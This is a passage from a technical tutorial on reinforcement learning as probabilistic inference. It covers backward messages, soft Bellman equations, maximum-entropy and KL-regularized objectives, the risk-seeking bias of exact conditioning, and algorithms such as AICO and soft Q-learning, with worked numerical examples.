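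βₜ(s, a) = exp( r(s, a) / α ) × ∑ₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) βₜ₊₁(s′)

The calculation starts with the state-action messages at step T and averages them into state messages. It uses those to compute the state-action messages at step T − 1, and continues this way back to the first step. If the starting state is known, the last state message computed, β₁(s₁), is the evidence.

### From messages to a policy

The messages cover only the present and later steps, although the agent conditions on all the optimality variables. The earlier ones drop out because of the way the joint probability factorizes. For a given state and action at step t, the probability that every optimality variable equals 1 is

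p(O₁:ₜ₋₁ = 1, sₜ) × p(aₜ | sₜ) × βₜ(sₜ, aₜ)

The first factor does not contain the action, so it cancels when we divide by the sum over actions to get a distribution over actions in the state sₜ. Earlier rewards affect the probability that the agent reaches sₜ, but they carry no further information about what to do there. This depends on the state being complete. If a machine's state left out how worn it was, past rewards would give information about the wear and so about the best action.

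Bayes' rule then gives the posterior policy:

p(aₜ | sₜ, Oₜ:T = 1) = p(aₜ | sₜ) βₜ(sₜ, aₜ) / βₜ(sₜ)

The prior is p(aₜ | sₜ), the likelihood is the state-action message, and the evidence is the state message. An action becomes more probable than it was under the prior if its message is above the average for the state, and less probable if it is below.

Levine drops the uniform prior from this formula as a constant, and Zhu and Boedecker and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* follow him. This is harmless if every state has the same number of actions. If the number varies, the uniform prior is a different constant in each state, and dropping it changes the policy. Suppose the agent has two actions, one leading to a state with a single available action and the other to a state with ten, and all rewards are zero. With the prior, the agent chooses each action with probability ½.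 Without it, the messages of the ten later actions are summed instead of averaged, and the agent chooses the second action with probability 10/11. Keeping the prior explicit avoids this problem and allows non-uniform priors.

### A two-step example

An agent goes left or right, and then up or down. Every action has one possible outcome, the prior gives each action probability ½, and α = 1. At the first step, the optimality variable equals 1 with probability 1 if the agent goes left and ½ if it goes right. At the second step, this probability is ¼ for both actions if the agent went left. If it went right, the probability is 1 for up and ½ for down. The rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities: 0 for a probability of 1, −0.69 for ½ and −1.39 for ¼.

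The backward pass takes four calculations:

1. At the second step, the state message is (¼ + ¼) / 2 = ¼ after left and (1 + ½) / 2 = ¾ after right.
2. At the first step, the state-action message is 1 × ¼ = ¼ for left and ½ × ¾ = ⅜ for right.
3. The average of these two is the evidence, 5/16.
4. The posterior probability of going right is ½ × ⅜ ÷ 5/16 = 3/5, and that of going left is 2/5.

By the same rule, after going right the agent goes up with probability ½ × 1 ÷ ¾ = ⅔. After going left, it chooses up or down with equal probability. Listing the four trajectories confirms these results, since the posterior from direct conditioning equals the product of the policy's choices:

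| Trajectory | Prior | Probability that O₁ = O₂ = 1 | Prior × probability | Posterior | Product of policy probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, up | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 2/5 × 1/2 |
| left, down | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 2/5 × 1/2 |
| right, up | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 2/5 | 3/5 × 2/3 |
| right, down | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/5 | 3/5 × 1/3 |

The fourth column sums to 5/16, the evidence from the backward pass.

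Left has the higher immediate reward. An agent that conditioned only on O₁ would go left with probability 1 / (1 + ½) = ⅔. Also conditioning on O₂ reverses the preference, because going right leads to a state with better options.

### Comparison with smoothing, and the cost

In hidden Markov model terms, each state-action pair is a hidden variable and each optimality variable is an observation. Inferring a hidden variable from both earlier and later observations is called *smoothing*, and it requires a forward and a backward pass. For the weather on day two, the climatologist multiplied a number from the left by a number from the right. An agent choosing an action needs only the number from the right, because it can see which state it is in. The forward pass is needed to compute the probability, given optimality, that the agent is in a particular state at step t.

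With |S| states and |A| actions, the recursion computes |S| × |A| messages at each step, each a sum over up to |S| next states. The number of operations is therefore proportional to |A| |S|² per step and T |A| |S|² over a horizon of T steps. With deterministic dynamics, each sum has a single term and the total falls to T |A| |S|. For a thousand states, ten actions and a hundred steps, the recursion takes about a billion operations, or a million if the dynamics are deterministic, even though there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences.

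Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the same order of computation, |A| |S|², for one sweep of the ordinary Bellman equation. The inference calculation therefore saves no computation over dynamic programming when the problem is small enough to list in a table.

### Soft values

The messages can become extremely small. Over a thousand steps with a reward of −1 each and α = 1, the message at the first step is exp(−1000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is too small for a computer to represent in standard double precision. Programs avoid this by storing logarithms, and the logarithms also have a meaning of their own. With the temperature written out, the definitions are

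Qₜ(s, a) = α log βₜ(s, a)

Vₜ(s) = α log βₜ(s)

Multiplying by α puts both quantities in the same units as the reward. They are called *soft values*, after the value functions of reinforcement learning, which give the best expected total reward from a state (V) or from a state and action (Q). Taking logarithms of the formula for the state message gives

Vₜ(s) = α log ∑ₐ p(a | s) exp( Qₜ(s, a) / α )

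This is a softened maximum. Exponentials magnify differences, so an action whose Q exceeds the others by several times α contributes nearly the whole sum. The result lies between the prior-weighted average of the Q values and their maximum. With n equally probable actions, it falls short of the maximum by at most α log n. For two such actions with Q values of 0 and −1, V is −0.49 at α = 10, close to the average of −0.5. It rises to −0.38 at α = 1 and −0.07 at α = 0.1, approaching the maximum of 0.

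Levine's V has no prior, so the sum replaces the average and V lies above the maximum by up to α log n. If every state has n actions, the two conventions differ by α log n for each remaining step, which shifts all the values at a given step equally and does not affect the policy. In soft values, the posterior policy is

p(aₜ | sₜ, Oₜ:T = 1) = p(aₜ | sₜ) exp( (Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ)) / α )

The logarithm also turns the product in the recursion into a sum. If each action has exactly one outcome s′, the recursion becomes

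Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Vₜ₊₁(s′)

Substituting this into the formula for V gives the *soft Bellman equation* for deterministic dynamics:

Vₜ(s) = α log ∑ₐ p(a | s) exp( (r(s, a) + Vₜ₊₁(s′)) / α )

The ordinary Bellman equation for the same problem is Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Vₜ₊₁(s′) ]. The recursion differs only in using a soft maximum over actions instead of a hard one. When the dynamics are random, however, the recursion also replaces the Bellman equation's average over next states with the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which makes the agent too optimistic about lucky outcomes.

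In the two-step example, V at the second step is log ¼ = −1.39 after left and log ¾ = −0.29 after right. Adding the immediate rewards gives first-step Q values of −1.39 for left and −0.98 for right, and the softened maximum of these is log 5/16 = −1.16. Ordinary dynamic programming would give Q values of −1.39 for left and −0.69 for right. The soft value of going right is lower because the agent will sometimes go down afterwards.

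The messages satisfy a linear equation because their recursion contains only sums and multiplications by fixed numbers. Kappen and colleagues use an even simpler version without actions. For each possible next state, they multiply the probability of moving there under the free dynamics, the exponential of the negative state cost, and the next state's message. The sum of these products is the current state's message. The best controller moves to each next state with probability proportional to its product, so a single pass yields both the values and the control.

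When a problem has no final step, the backward recursion has no base case. If the rewards are discounted by γ, the usual procedure is to start from arbitrary values and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly until they settle. With deterministic dynamics, the discounted soft update sets Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ V(s′), then sets V(s) to the softened maximum of Q(s, a) over actions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the soft update converges at the same rate as the ordinary one, multiplying the largest error by at most γ in every sweep. With γ = 0.99, reducing the error a hundredfold can take 459 sweeps.

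### Reward plus entropy

The posterior policy sometimes chooses the lower-valued action, so it does not maximize expected reward. In a deterministic environment, it maximizes expected reward plus α times the policy's entropy. Levine and Zhu and Boedecker prove this by computing the KL divergence of a candidate policy's trajectory distribution from the trajectory posterior.

Suppose the starting state is fixed, every state has n actions and the prior is uniform. Each sequence of T actions then has prior probability n⁻ᵀ, and its posterior probability is n⁻ᵀ exp(R(τ) / α) / p(O₁:T = 1). An agent that follows a policy π produces the trajectory with probability ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ). Putting these two expressions into the definition of KL divergence and multiplying by α gives

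α KL = E[ α ∑ₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] + α T log n − E[ R(τ) ] + α log p(O₁:T = 1)

The average of −log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the entropy of the policy at step t, averaged over the states the agent visits there. Rearranging gives

E[ R(τ) ] + α ∑ₜ E[ H(π(· | sₜ)) ] = α log p(O₁:T = 1) + α T log n − α KL

The policy affects the right-hand side only through the KL divergence, which is never negative, so the sum of reward and entropy is highest when the divergence is zero. The posterior policy makes it zero because, with deterministic dynamics, the posterior probability of a trajectory is the product of that policy's action probabilities, as in the last column of the trajectory table.

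For the two-step example at α = 1, the highest possible sum is log 5/16 + 2 log 2 = 0.223:

| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| always right, then up | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| every action with probability ½ | −1.213 | 1.386 | 0.173 |
| posterior policy | −1.109 | 1.332 | 0.223 |

The first policy earns the most reward but has no entropy, while the second has the most entropy but earns less reward than the posterior policy. Choosing actions to maximize this sum is called *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*. In this derivation, the entropy term follows from conditioning on the optimality variables, whether or not randomness is desirable in the task.

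When the dynamics are random, conditioning on optimality also changes the environment's transition probabilities, so the transition terms no longer cancel. Deriving the simple sum of reward and entropy then requires a different argument.

### Temperatures near zero

The cost of the entropy term shrinks with the temperature. The posterior policy's sum of reward and entropy is at least the reward of the best plan, and its entropy is at most T log n, so its expected reward can fall short of the best plan's by no more than α T log n. In the example, keeping the rewards fixed and lowering α gives:

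| α | Probability of going right | Expected reward | V at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | −1.109 | −1.163 |
| 0.5 | 71% | −0.990 | −1.106 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | −0.695 | −0.831 |

The best total reward is −0.693. The expected reward approaches it faster than V does, because V still includes a penalty of nearly α log 4 for departing from the prior.

When several plans are equally good, the zero-temperature limit depends on the prior. In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) penalize the KL divergence from a reference policy, which has the same role as the action prior. They prove that in finite problems the optimal policy converges to a unique limit as the temperature goes to zero. Among all policies with the highest return, this limit has the lowest divergence from the reference. The result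 requires at least one such policy to have finite divergence, because the regularized policy can never take an action that has zero probability under the reference.

In this limit, the policy need not choose uniformly among the best actions. Suppose three trajectories in a two-step problem tie for the highest total reward: left then up, right then up, and right then down. Under a uniform prior, each has posterior probability close to ⅓ at a low temperature, so the agent goes right about ⅔ of the time, although going left is just as good. The soft values of the two first actions differ by about α log 2. This difference vanishes as α approaches 0, but the policy depends on the difference divided by α, so the 2-to-1 ratio remains.

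Jhaveri and colleagues propose calculating the action values at one temperature and acting at a higher one, then lowering both to zero so that the ratio of the lower to the higher also goes to zero. In the three-trajectory example, the difference in values shrinks faster than the temperature that divides it, so the agent's first choice approaches 50–50. In general, the policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the best actions in each state. At any positive temperature, though, this policy is not optimal for the penalized objective.

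With continuous actions, the softened maximum may never approach the true maximum. In an example from the same paper, the agent chooses a number between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of 1 if the number is exactly ½ and 0 otherwise. A uniform prior gives ½ zero probability, so V is 0 at every temperature, although the highest reward is 1. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore treat the best value available under the reference policy as the realistic target.

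### The same equation in econometrics

Economists arrived at the softened maximum in a different way. Rawat and Rust compare inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, with *dynamic discrete choice*, a family of econometric models of people who repeatedly choose among a few options. In these models, each option's value includes a random shock that only the person sees. The person always takes the best option, but the choices look random to the researcher.

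If the shocks are independent draws from an extreme value distribution with scale α, the probability of choosing an option is exp(Q / α) divided by the sum of that quantity over all options. This is the posterior policy under a uniform prior. The value of the best option, averaged over the unseen shocks, is the softened maximum plus a constant. In the two-step example, a person who added such shocks to the first-step values of −1.39 and −0.98 and chose the larger total would go right 60% of the time.

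The formulas match those of dynamic discrete choice, but the randomness has a different source. In the inference model, the agent itself randomizes and sometimes picks an action it values less. In dynamic discrete choice, the agent's choices look random only because the researcher doesn't observe everything that determines them. A researcher who fits the soft policy to recorded choices cannot tell from those choices alone which account is right.

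### Approximate messages

Storing a message for every state is possible only when there are few states. If a state consists of d continuous quantities and each is divided into N values, there are Nᵈ states. A robot with 39 joints and ten positions per joint would have 10³⁹ states, not counting velocities.

One remedy is to split the state into parts. In the block-stacking task of Kappen and colleagues, a full table of arrangements for 40 blocks on 8 positions would need about 6.6 trillion entries. A graphical model with a separate variable for each position's height needs only small tables, and the cluster variation method passes approximate messages among them. They applied this method to a problem of this size over 80 steps, with a cost that encouraged the blocks to gather in one stack. Because they did not specify a final arrangement, far more states kept a significant probability at late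 steps, which made inference harder. Belief propagation gave no reliable result for this type of problem.

Another remedy is to assume that every message is Gaussian, so that a mean and a variance describe it completely. Suppose a single joint starts at position 0 and moves by u at each of two steps, at a cost of u² / 2 per move. The final position x should be close to 2, with a cost of (x − 2)² / 2. At α = 1, the cost of each move is equivalent to a Gaussian prior over u with mean 0 and variance 1, and the final cost gives a Gaussian message over x with mean 2 and variance 1.

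Passing the message back one step adds the variance of the move, so the message about the position after the first move has mean 2 and variance 2. Multiplying it by the prior over the first move gives a Gaussian posterior with mean ⅔. From position ⅔, the same calculation gives a second move of ⅔, so the joint ends at 4/3. Minimizing the total cost directly gives the same two moves. The joint stops short of 2 because moving further would increase the movement cost by more than it would reduce the cost of missing the target.

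Toussaint derived the general version for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, using vectors for the means and matrices for the variances. His backward messages match the Riccati equations, the standard recursion for such control problems, except that the noise combines with the cost of control. In the classical solution, the best control does not depend on the amount of noise.

A humanoid robot's dynamics and costs are not of this form, so Toussaint approximates them locally. His algorithm, *approximate inference control* (AICO), sweeps forwards and backwards along the trajectory. At each step, it carries out three operations:

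1. It takes the robot's most probable posture at that step under the current messages.
2. It replaces the dynamics and costs with a linear and a quadratic approximation around that posture.
3. It recomputes the forward message, the backward message and the message from the cost. If the most probable posture has moved too far from the point of approximation, it repeats the step.

The forward messages are essential here, although an agent in a known state does not need them. Toussaint stresses that classical control methods have no counterpart to them. Combined with the backward messages, they give an estimate of where the robot will be at each moment, which is where the approximation has to be accurate. The established method iLQG instead approximates the problem along a whole trajectory at once, solves the Riccati equations, computes a new trajectory and repeats.

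Toussaint compared the methods in simulation on the 39-joint humanoid, with trajectories of 200 steps. In one task, the robot had to reach a point far below a large obstacle in front of its head. In the other, its hand started under a table and had to go around the edge. The costs penalized collisions, loss of balance and missing the target. He tried a strict and a loose requirement for hitting the target, and randomized the target's position ten times for each. The table gives the average time each method took to come within 0.01 of the best known cost, with AICO in its generally fastest configuration:

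| Task | Target requirement | AICO | iLQG |
|---|---|---|---|
| under the obstacle | strict | 3.24 s | 6.04 s |
| under the obstacle | loose | 2.15 s | 4.22 s |
| around the table | strict | 2.33 s | 5.68 s |
| around the table | loose | 2.32 s | 5.28 s |

AICO was roughly twice as fast as iLQG in every row. Each AICO sweep took longer than an iLQG iteration, but AICO needed fewer sweeps, and Toussaint suggests that the forward messages made its adjustments more accurate. A gradient method that described the trajectory with smooth curves did much worse than either. The final costs of AICO and iLQG were the same to two decimal places, so AICO was faster but its movements were no better. The timings come from a single simulator and ten targets per row, and individual runs varied widely in some rows.

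## Random environments and the variational lower bound, 2010 to 2018

Conditioning on optimality changes the probabilities of whatever is uncertain in a trajectory. When each action has a single outcome, only the agent's choices are uncertain. In a random environment the outcomes are uncertain too, and conditioning makes the favourable ones more probable. The resulting policy therefore suits an environment where favourable outcomes are more likely than they really are.

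### A gamble

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, each with prior probability ½, and α = 1. The safe action leads to a state in which the optimality variable equals 1 with probability 0.25. The gamble is equally likely to lead to a good state, where this probability is 1, or a bad state, where it is 0.01. The reward is the log of this probability, so the safe action has a reward of log 0.25 = −1.39, while the gamble gives either 0 or −4.61, an average of −2.30. An agent that maximizes expected reward therefore chooses the safe action.

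Exact conditioning favours the gamble. Take 10,000 simulated episodes in which the agent chooses at random, and discard every episode in which the optimality variable is 0:

| Episode | Before filtering | After filtering | Share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe action | 5,000 | 1,250 | 33.1% |
| gamble, good state | 2,500 | 2,500 | 66.2% |
| gamble, bad state | 2,500 | 25 | 0.7% |

The agent gambled in 2,525 of the 3,775 surviving episodes, so the posterior policy gambles with probability 0.67. The true chance of success is 50%, but 99% of the surviving gambles succeeded because the filter removed nearly all the failures.

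In general, the posterior probability of a move by the environment is its true probability times the backward message of the state it leads to, renormalized:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, O₁:T = 1) = p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) βₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) / ∑ₛ′ p(s′ | sₜ, aₜ) βₜ₊₁(s′)

For the gamble, this is ½ × 1 divided by ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01, or 0.99. Taking logarithms of the message recursion gives the corresponding soft value:

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log ∑ₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) exp( Vₜ₊₁(s′) / α )

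Levine calls the behaviour this recursion produces risk-seeking. One very good outcome can dominate the sum, even if terrible outcomes are likely. The gamble's Q is log 0.505 = −0.68, above the safe action's −1.39.

Levine also describes exact conditioning as giving the agent some control over the dynamics, at a penalty for departing from the true ones. In the gamble, raising the chance of success from 50% to 99% cuts the expected loss from 2.303 to 0.046, and the KL divergence of the new odds from the true ones is 0.638. The expected loss and the KL divergence sum to 0.683, the negative of the gamble's soft value, and no other odds give a lower sum.

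The same effect explains why noise affected the control cost in Toussaint's messages. Suppose a joint starts at position 0 and makes one move u, at a cost of u² / 2. Noise with variance 1 then shifts it, and the final position x costs (x − 2)² / 2. Without noise, the best move is 1. Exact conditioning gives an average move of ⅔ and a posterior mean of ⅔ for the noise, because it treats the noise as a second move that the agent can make.

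### Risk and temperature

Besides conditioning on the evidence, one can look for the policy that maximizes it. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control as Rao-Blackwellized Markovian Score Climbing* (2023) takes this approach, with the inverse temperature η = 1 / α multiplying the cost. Maximizing the evidence then minimizes a risk-sensitive version of the expected cost, which becomes the ordinary, risk-neutral expected cost only in the limit as η goes to 0.

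An agent that always gambles has a risk-sensitive value of α log( ½ exp(0) + ½ exp(−4.61 / α) ). This value is −0.68 at α = 1 and approaches the true average of −2.30 as α grows. By this measure, the safe action is better when the temperature α is above about 2.6.

Exact conditioning is furthest from risk-neutral at low temperatures, even though that is where the trajectory posterior of a deterministic environment comes closest to plain reward maximization. At α = 0.1, the posterior policy gambles more than 99.99% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, only the best possible outcome of each action counts.

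### Maximum causal entropy

The same optimism distorts inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose someone gambles two times out of seven, and a researcher who knows the rewards of the gamble's two outcomes wants to infer the reward of the safe action. If the researcher explains the choices by exact conditioning, the safe action must have a reward of 0.23, which is higher than the gamble's best outcome. Exact conditioning amounts to assuming that the person can influence chance, so only a very attractive alternative could explain why they gamble so rarely.

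Ziebart and colleagues had proposed maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. According to Levine, they introduced *maximum causal entropy* in 2010 to deal with stochastic dynamics. The new quantity is the entropy of each action given only the states and earlier actions that precede it:

H(A ‖ S) = −∑ₜ E[ log π(aₜ | s₁:ₜ, a₁:ₜ₋₁) ]

The ordinary conditional entropy of the actions instead conditions each action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. In the gamble, the final state reveals which action the agent took, so the entropy of the action given all the states is zero, even if the agent chose by tossing a fair coin. In that case the causal entropy is log 2, because the agent had not seen the final state when it chose.

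The principle selects the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that reproduce certain averages in the recorded behaviour, such as a driver's average distance travelled on motorways. The solution has the exponential form of the posterior policy, except that each action's value uses the true average over next states. In the gamble, this gives the correct reward of −1.39 for the safe action. Ziebart's argument is based on what a decision-maker can know at the time of acting and does not require optimality variables, but Levine shows that the resulting algorithm is identical to variational inference with the dynamics held fixed.

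### Fixing the dynamics

The variational version approximates the trajectory posterior as closely as possible while allowing only the policy to vary. The approximating distribution q(τ) is the trajectory distribution of a policy π under the true starting-state and transition probabilities. In *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Hartikainen and colleagues (2018) argue against using the exact posterior as a policy because it assumes that the environment's transitions can shift towards good outcomes, and because it is intractable in continuous problems. Fitting a restricted q avoids both problems, since one can fix the dynamics and limit the policy to a convenient family, such as Gaussians.

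The derivation of the objective starts from the evidence, the sum of p₀(τ) exp(R(τ) / α) over all trajectories. It has four steps:

1. Multiply and divide each term by q(τ), which turns the sum into an average over trajectories drawn from q:

 log p(O₁:T = 1) = log E[ p₀(τ) exp(R(τ) / α) / q(τ) ], with τ drawn from q

2. Move the logarithm inside the average. By *Jensen's inequality*, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. For 1 and 0.01, the logarithm of the average is −0.68 and the average of the logarithms is −2.30. So

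 log p(O₁:T = 1) ≥ E[ R(τ) / α + log( p₀(τ) / q(τ) ) ]

3. Cancel the dynamics. The distributions p₀ and q contain the same starting-state and transition probabilities, so their ratio contains only the action probabilities:

 p₀(τ) / q(τ) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)

4. The average of log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / p(aₜ | sₜ) ) over actions drawn from the policy is the KL divergence of the policy from the action prior in state sₜ. Substituting this and multiplying by α gives

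 α log p(O₁:T = 1) ≥ E[ R(τ) ] − α ∑ₜ E[ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ p(· | sₜ) ) ]

The right-hand side is the *variational lower bound*, here in units of reward. This *KL-regularized objective* is expected reward minus α times the policy's KL divergence from the action prior, averaged over the states the policy visits. With a uniform prior, the bound equals expected reward plus α times entropy, up to a constant. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning therefore follows from the inference problem in random environments too, but as an approximation. The same expression applies when the actions are the words of a language model's response.

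The third step also lets an agent estimate the bound from its own experience without knowing the transition probabilities, because they cancel. It needs only the rewards it received and the probabilities of its actions under its policy and the prior. Haarnoja and colleagues note that the agent can sample the true dynamics instead of modelling them.

### The size of the gap

Jensen's inequality shows that the bound never exceeds the log evidence, but not how far below it lies. The definition of the trajectory posterior gives the exact difference. It implies that p₀(τ) exp(R(τ) / α) equals p(τ | O₁:T = 1) × p(O₁:T = 1). Substituting this into the average in the second step gives

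bound / α = log p(O₁:T = 1) − KL( q(τ) ‖ p(τ | O₁:T = 1) )

The gap between the log evidence and the variational lower bound is the KL divergence of the approximating distribution from the trajectory posterior. The log evidence does not depend on the policy, so raising the bound reduces this divergence by the same amount.

In the two-step, four-trajectory problem, the log evidence is log 5/16 = −1.163. A uniform policy has an expected reward of −1.213 and no divergence from the prior, so its bound is −1.213 and the gap is 0.050. The KL divergence of four equally probable trajectories from the posterior probabilities of 1/5, 1/5, 2/5 and 1/5 is also 0.050. The posterior policy reduces the gap to zero because every action in this problem has only one outcome.

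In the gamble, the log evidence is log 0.3775 = −0.974, and no policy comes close to it:

| Policy | Probability of gambling | Expected reward | KL from prior | Bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always safe | 0 | −1.386 | 0.693 | −2.079 | 1.105 |
| best under fixed dynamics | 0.29 | −1.648 | 0.095 | −1.743 | 0.769 |
| uniform | 0.50 | −1.844 | 0 | −1.844 | 0.870 |
| exact posterior policy | 0.67 | −1.999 | 0.058 | −2.057 | 1.083 |
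| always gamble | 1 | −2.303 | 0.693 | −2.996 | 2.022 |

The exact posterior policy has a lower expected reward and a lower variational bound than choosing at random, because it is based on a 99% chance of success, which is higher than the actual chance in the environment.

The gap of the best policy has two parts. The first, 0.306, is the policy's divergence from the exact posterior policy. The second comes from the environment. When the agent gambles, the real odds of 50–50 diverge by 1.619 from the posterior odds of 99 to 1, and the best policy gambles with probability 2/7, so this part is 0.463. A policy that never gambles would avoid the second part, but it would diverge by 1.105 from the posterior policy, which gambles more often than not. The gap can close only if q is allowed to change the environment's odds, which the agent cannot do.

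The restriction also applies to planners that choose a whole sequence of actions in advance. In *Variational Inference MPC using Normalizing Flows and Out-of-Distribution Projection* (2022), the approximating distribution keeps the probabilities of the states given the controls and replaces only the distribution over control sequences. The entropy term keeps that distribution from collapsing onto a single best sequence.

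### The recursion with expected next values

Backward recursion finds the policy that maximizes the bound. At the last step, in state s, the policy determines the quantity

∑ₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) − α log( π(a | s) / p(a | s) ) ]

Let V_T(s) be the softened maximum of the rewards, and let π* be the exponential policy that goes with it, as in the deterministic case. Then r(s, a) = V_T(s) + α log( π*(a | s) / p(a | s) ). When we substitute this for the reward, the prior cancels and the quantity becomes

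V_T(s) − α KL( π(· | s) ‖ π*(· | s) )

The best choice is π = π*, which leaves V_T(s). At an earlier step, an action brings its immediate reward and then the value of whichever state follows, assuming the agent acts well from there. The average of that later value uses the true transition probabilities, because q contains no others:

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + ∑ₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

The algebra of the last step then applies with Q in place of r, so Vₜ(s) is the softened maximum of Qₜ(s, a), and the best policy keeps its exponential form. This recursion, the *soft Bellman equation* for random dynamics, takes a softened maximum over the agent's actions and a plain average over possible next states. If the starting state is known, V₁(s₁) is the highest value the bound can reach.

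| | Exact conditioning | Fixed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the next state to Q | α log of the average of exp(V / α) | average of V |
| Q for the gamble, α = 1 | −0.683 | −2.303 |
| Probability of gambling, α = 1 | 67% | 29% |
| Probability of gambling, α = 0.1 | over 99.99% | 0.01% |
| V at the first step, α = 1 | −0.974, the log evidence | −1.743, the best bound |

With fixed dynamics, lowering the temperature α does recover ordinary reinforcement learning. At α = 1, the agent still gambles 29% of the time because of the uniform prior, but this share falls to zero as α approaches 0.

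Discounting also keeps its intended meaning, multiplying the average next value by γ. In the joint example, the average move returns to 1, because averaging a quadratic value function over noise only adds a constant. Levine notes that for linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the mean of the maximum-entropy policy is exactly the optimal deterministic control. In other settings, the average action of a soft policy may not be the best one.

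Derivations sometimes mix the two recursions. Millidge and colleagues start from a bound with expected reward and entropy, but their recursion for Q contains the logarithm of an average over next states. In a random environment, that recursion is the one for exact conditioning and does not maximize their bound.

When the dynamics are known but nonlinear, the averages and softened maxima usually have no closed form. *Variational Dynamic Programming for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) rewrites each backward step as a KL minimization and fits a single Gaussian over the state and control, which gives both an approximate policy and an approximate value function. On a noisy inverted pendulum, the resulting policy kept the pendulum stable and was more random than that of a standard controller based on linearized dynamics.

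### Policy gradients with an entropy term

When the dynamics are unknown or the states too numerous, an agent can optimize the bound by trial and error. The most direct way is to write the policy as a neural network and follow the gradient of the bound. Levine's derivation, with the prior and temperature written out, gives

∇J = E[ ∑ₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ( Gₜ − b(sₜ) ) ]

Here b(sₜ) is a baseline, which can be any number that depends only on the state, and it reduces the noise in the estimate. Gₜ is the sum, from step t to the end, of the rewards minus the penalties α log( π(a | s) / p(a | s) ). Without the penalty, this is the standard policy gradient, which makes an action more probable if the rewards from that step on add up to more than the baseline. With the penalty, the agent's reward at each step also depends on how probable the action was under the policy, relative to the prior. For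 example, if the prior gives each of two actions probability ½ and α = 1, an action that the policy takes with probability 0.9 loses 0.59 from its reward, and one that it takes with probability 0.1 gains 1.61.

Many reinforcement learning programs already used an entropy bonus to keep the policy from becoming deterministic too early. Levine traces this *entropy regularization* to the early 1990s and points out that it usually doesn't maximize the bound. It raises the policy's entropy in the states the agent visits, but doesn't reward the agent for reaching states where the policy can have higher entropy. In the problem with three equally good plans, two of which begin by going right, a low-temperature agent that maximizes the bound goes right two-thirds of the time, while one with the usual entropy bonus would go right half the time. Levine considers the bound easier to implement, since the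 program only has to subtract log π from the reward.

*Boltzmann exploration*, another closely related method, chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q / α) but learns Q with the ordinary hard maximum. In the four-trajectory problem, it goes right at the first step with probability ⅔, compared with ⅗ for the soft policy, because the hard Q values are calculated as if the agent will always go up at the next step, although it will sometimes go down.

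### Soft Q-learning

A second family of algorithms learns the soft values instead of following the gradient. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) describes one such method, *soft Q-learning*. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), and a replay buffer stores the agent's past transitions. For each stored transition from s to s′, the algorithm moves the network's output towards the target r + γ V(s′), where V(s′) is the softened maximum of the Q values in s′. As in other Q-learning programs, an older copy of the network supplies the Q values for the target, which makes learning more stable.

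The target contains a single next state, whereas the soft Bellman equation averages over all possible next states. A single next state is enough because minimizing squared error over many transitions pulls the estimate towards the mean of the targets. A network trained on the outcomes of the gamble would receive targets of 0 and −4.61 equally often and learn −2.30. The logarithm of an average of exponentials could not be learned so simply from single transitions. Holding the dynamics fixed therefore removes the optimism and also makes the recursion easy to estimate from experience.

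With a few discrete actions, the program can compute V and the policy by summing over them. With continuous actions, such as a robot's joint torques, the softened maximum becomes an integral, and it is difficult to draw an action with probability proportional to exp(Q / α). Haarnoja and colleagues estimate the integral by sampling, and train a second network to convert random noise into actions that follow this distribution.

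*Stein variational gradient descent* trains that second network. It draws several actions for the same state and moves each according to two terms. The first moves the actions towards higher Q, with nearby actions sharing their gradients. The second pushes the actions apart, so that they cover the whole distribution instead of gathering at its peak. Without the second term, the network would learn only the most probable action, and the method would resemble the deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a leading algorithm for continuous control at the time, except for the softened values. All the experiments used DDPG as the comparison.

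Haarnoja and colleagues began with a point that moves in two dimensions and earns reward near any of four symmetrically placed goals. Soft Q-learning reached all four, choosing among them at random, whereas DDPG committed to one. The other tests involved simulated robots:

- A swimming snake earned a reward equal to its speed in either direction, but a larger reward lay beyond a finish line in one of them. Every soft Q-learning run ended up swimming towards the finish line. So did 80% of the DDPG runs, while the other 20% settled on the wrong direction.
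- A four-legged robot had to get through a maze with two passages that looked identical at first, one of them blocked. All the soft Q-learning runs found the open passage, compared with 60% of the DDPG runs.
- A four-legged robot first learned to move quickly in any direction, and then had to run along hallways or around a U-shaped bend. Starting from the soft policy, it learned the new tasks faster, on average over ten random seeds, than DDPG starting from scratch. Pretraining with DDPG was a poor start, because the robot had learned to run in one arbitrary direction.

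The results support the claim that a maximum-entropy policy keeps several good options open during learning. However, the tasks suited that ability, since each offered several equally rewarding options early on and a reason to choose between them later. The comparison also changed both the softened values and the spread among sampled actions, so it does not separate their effects.

### Soft actor-critic

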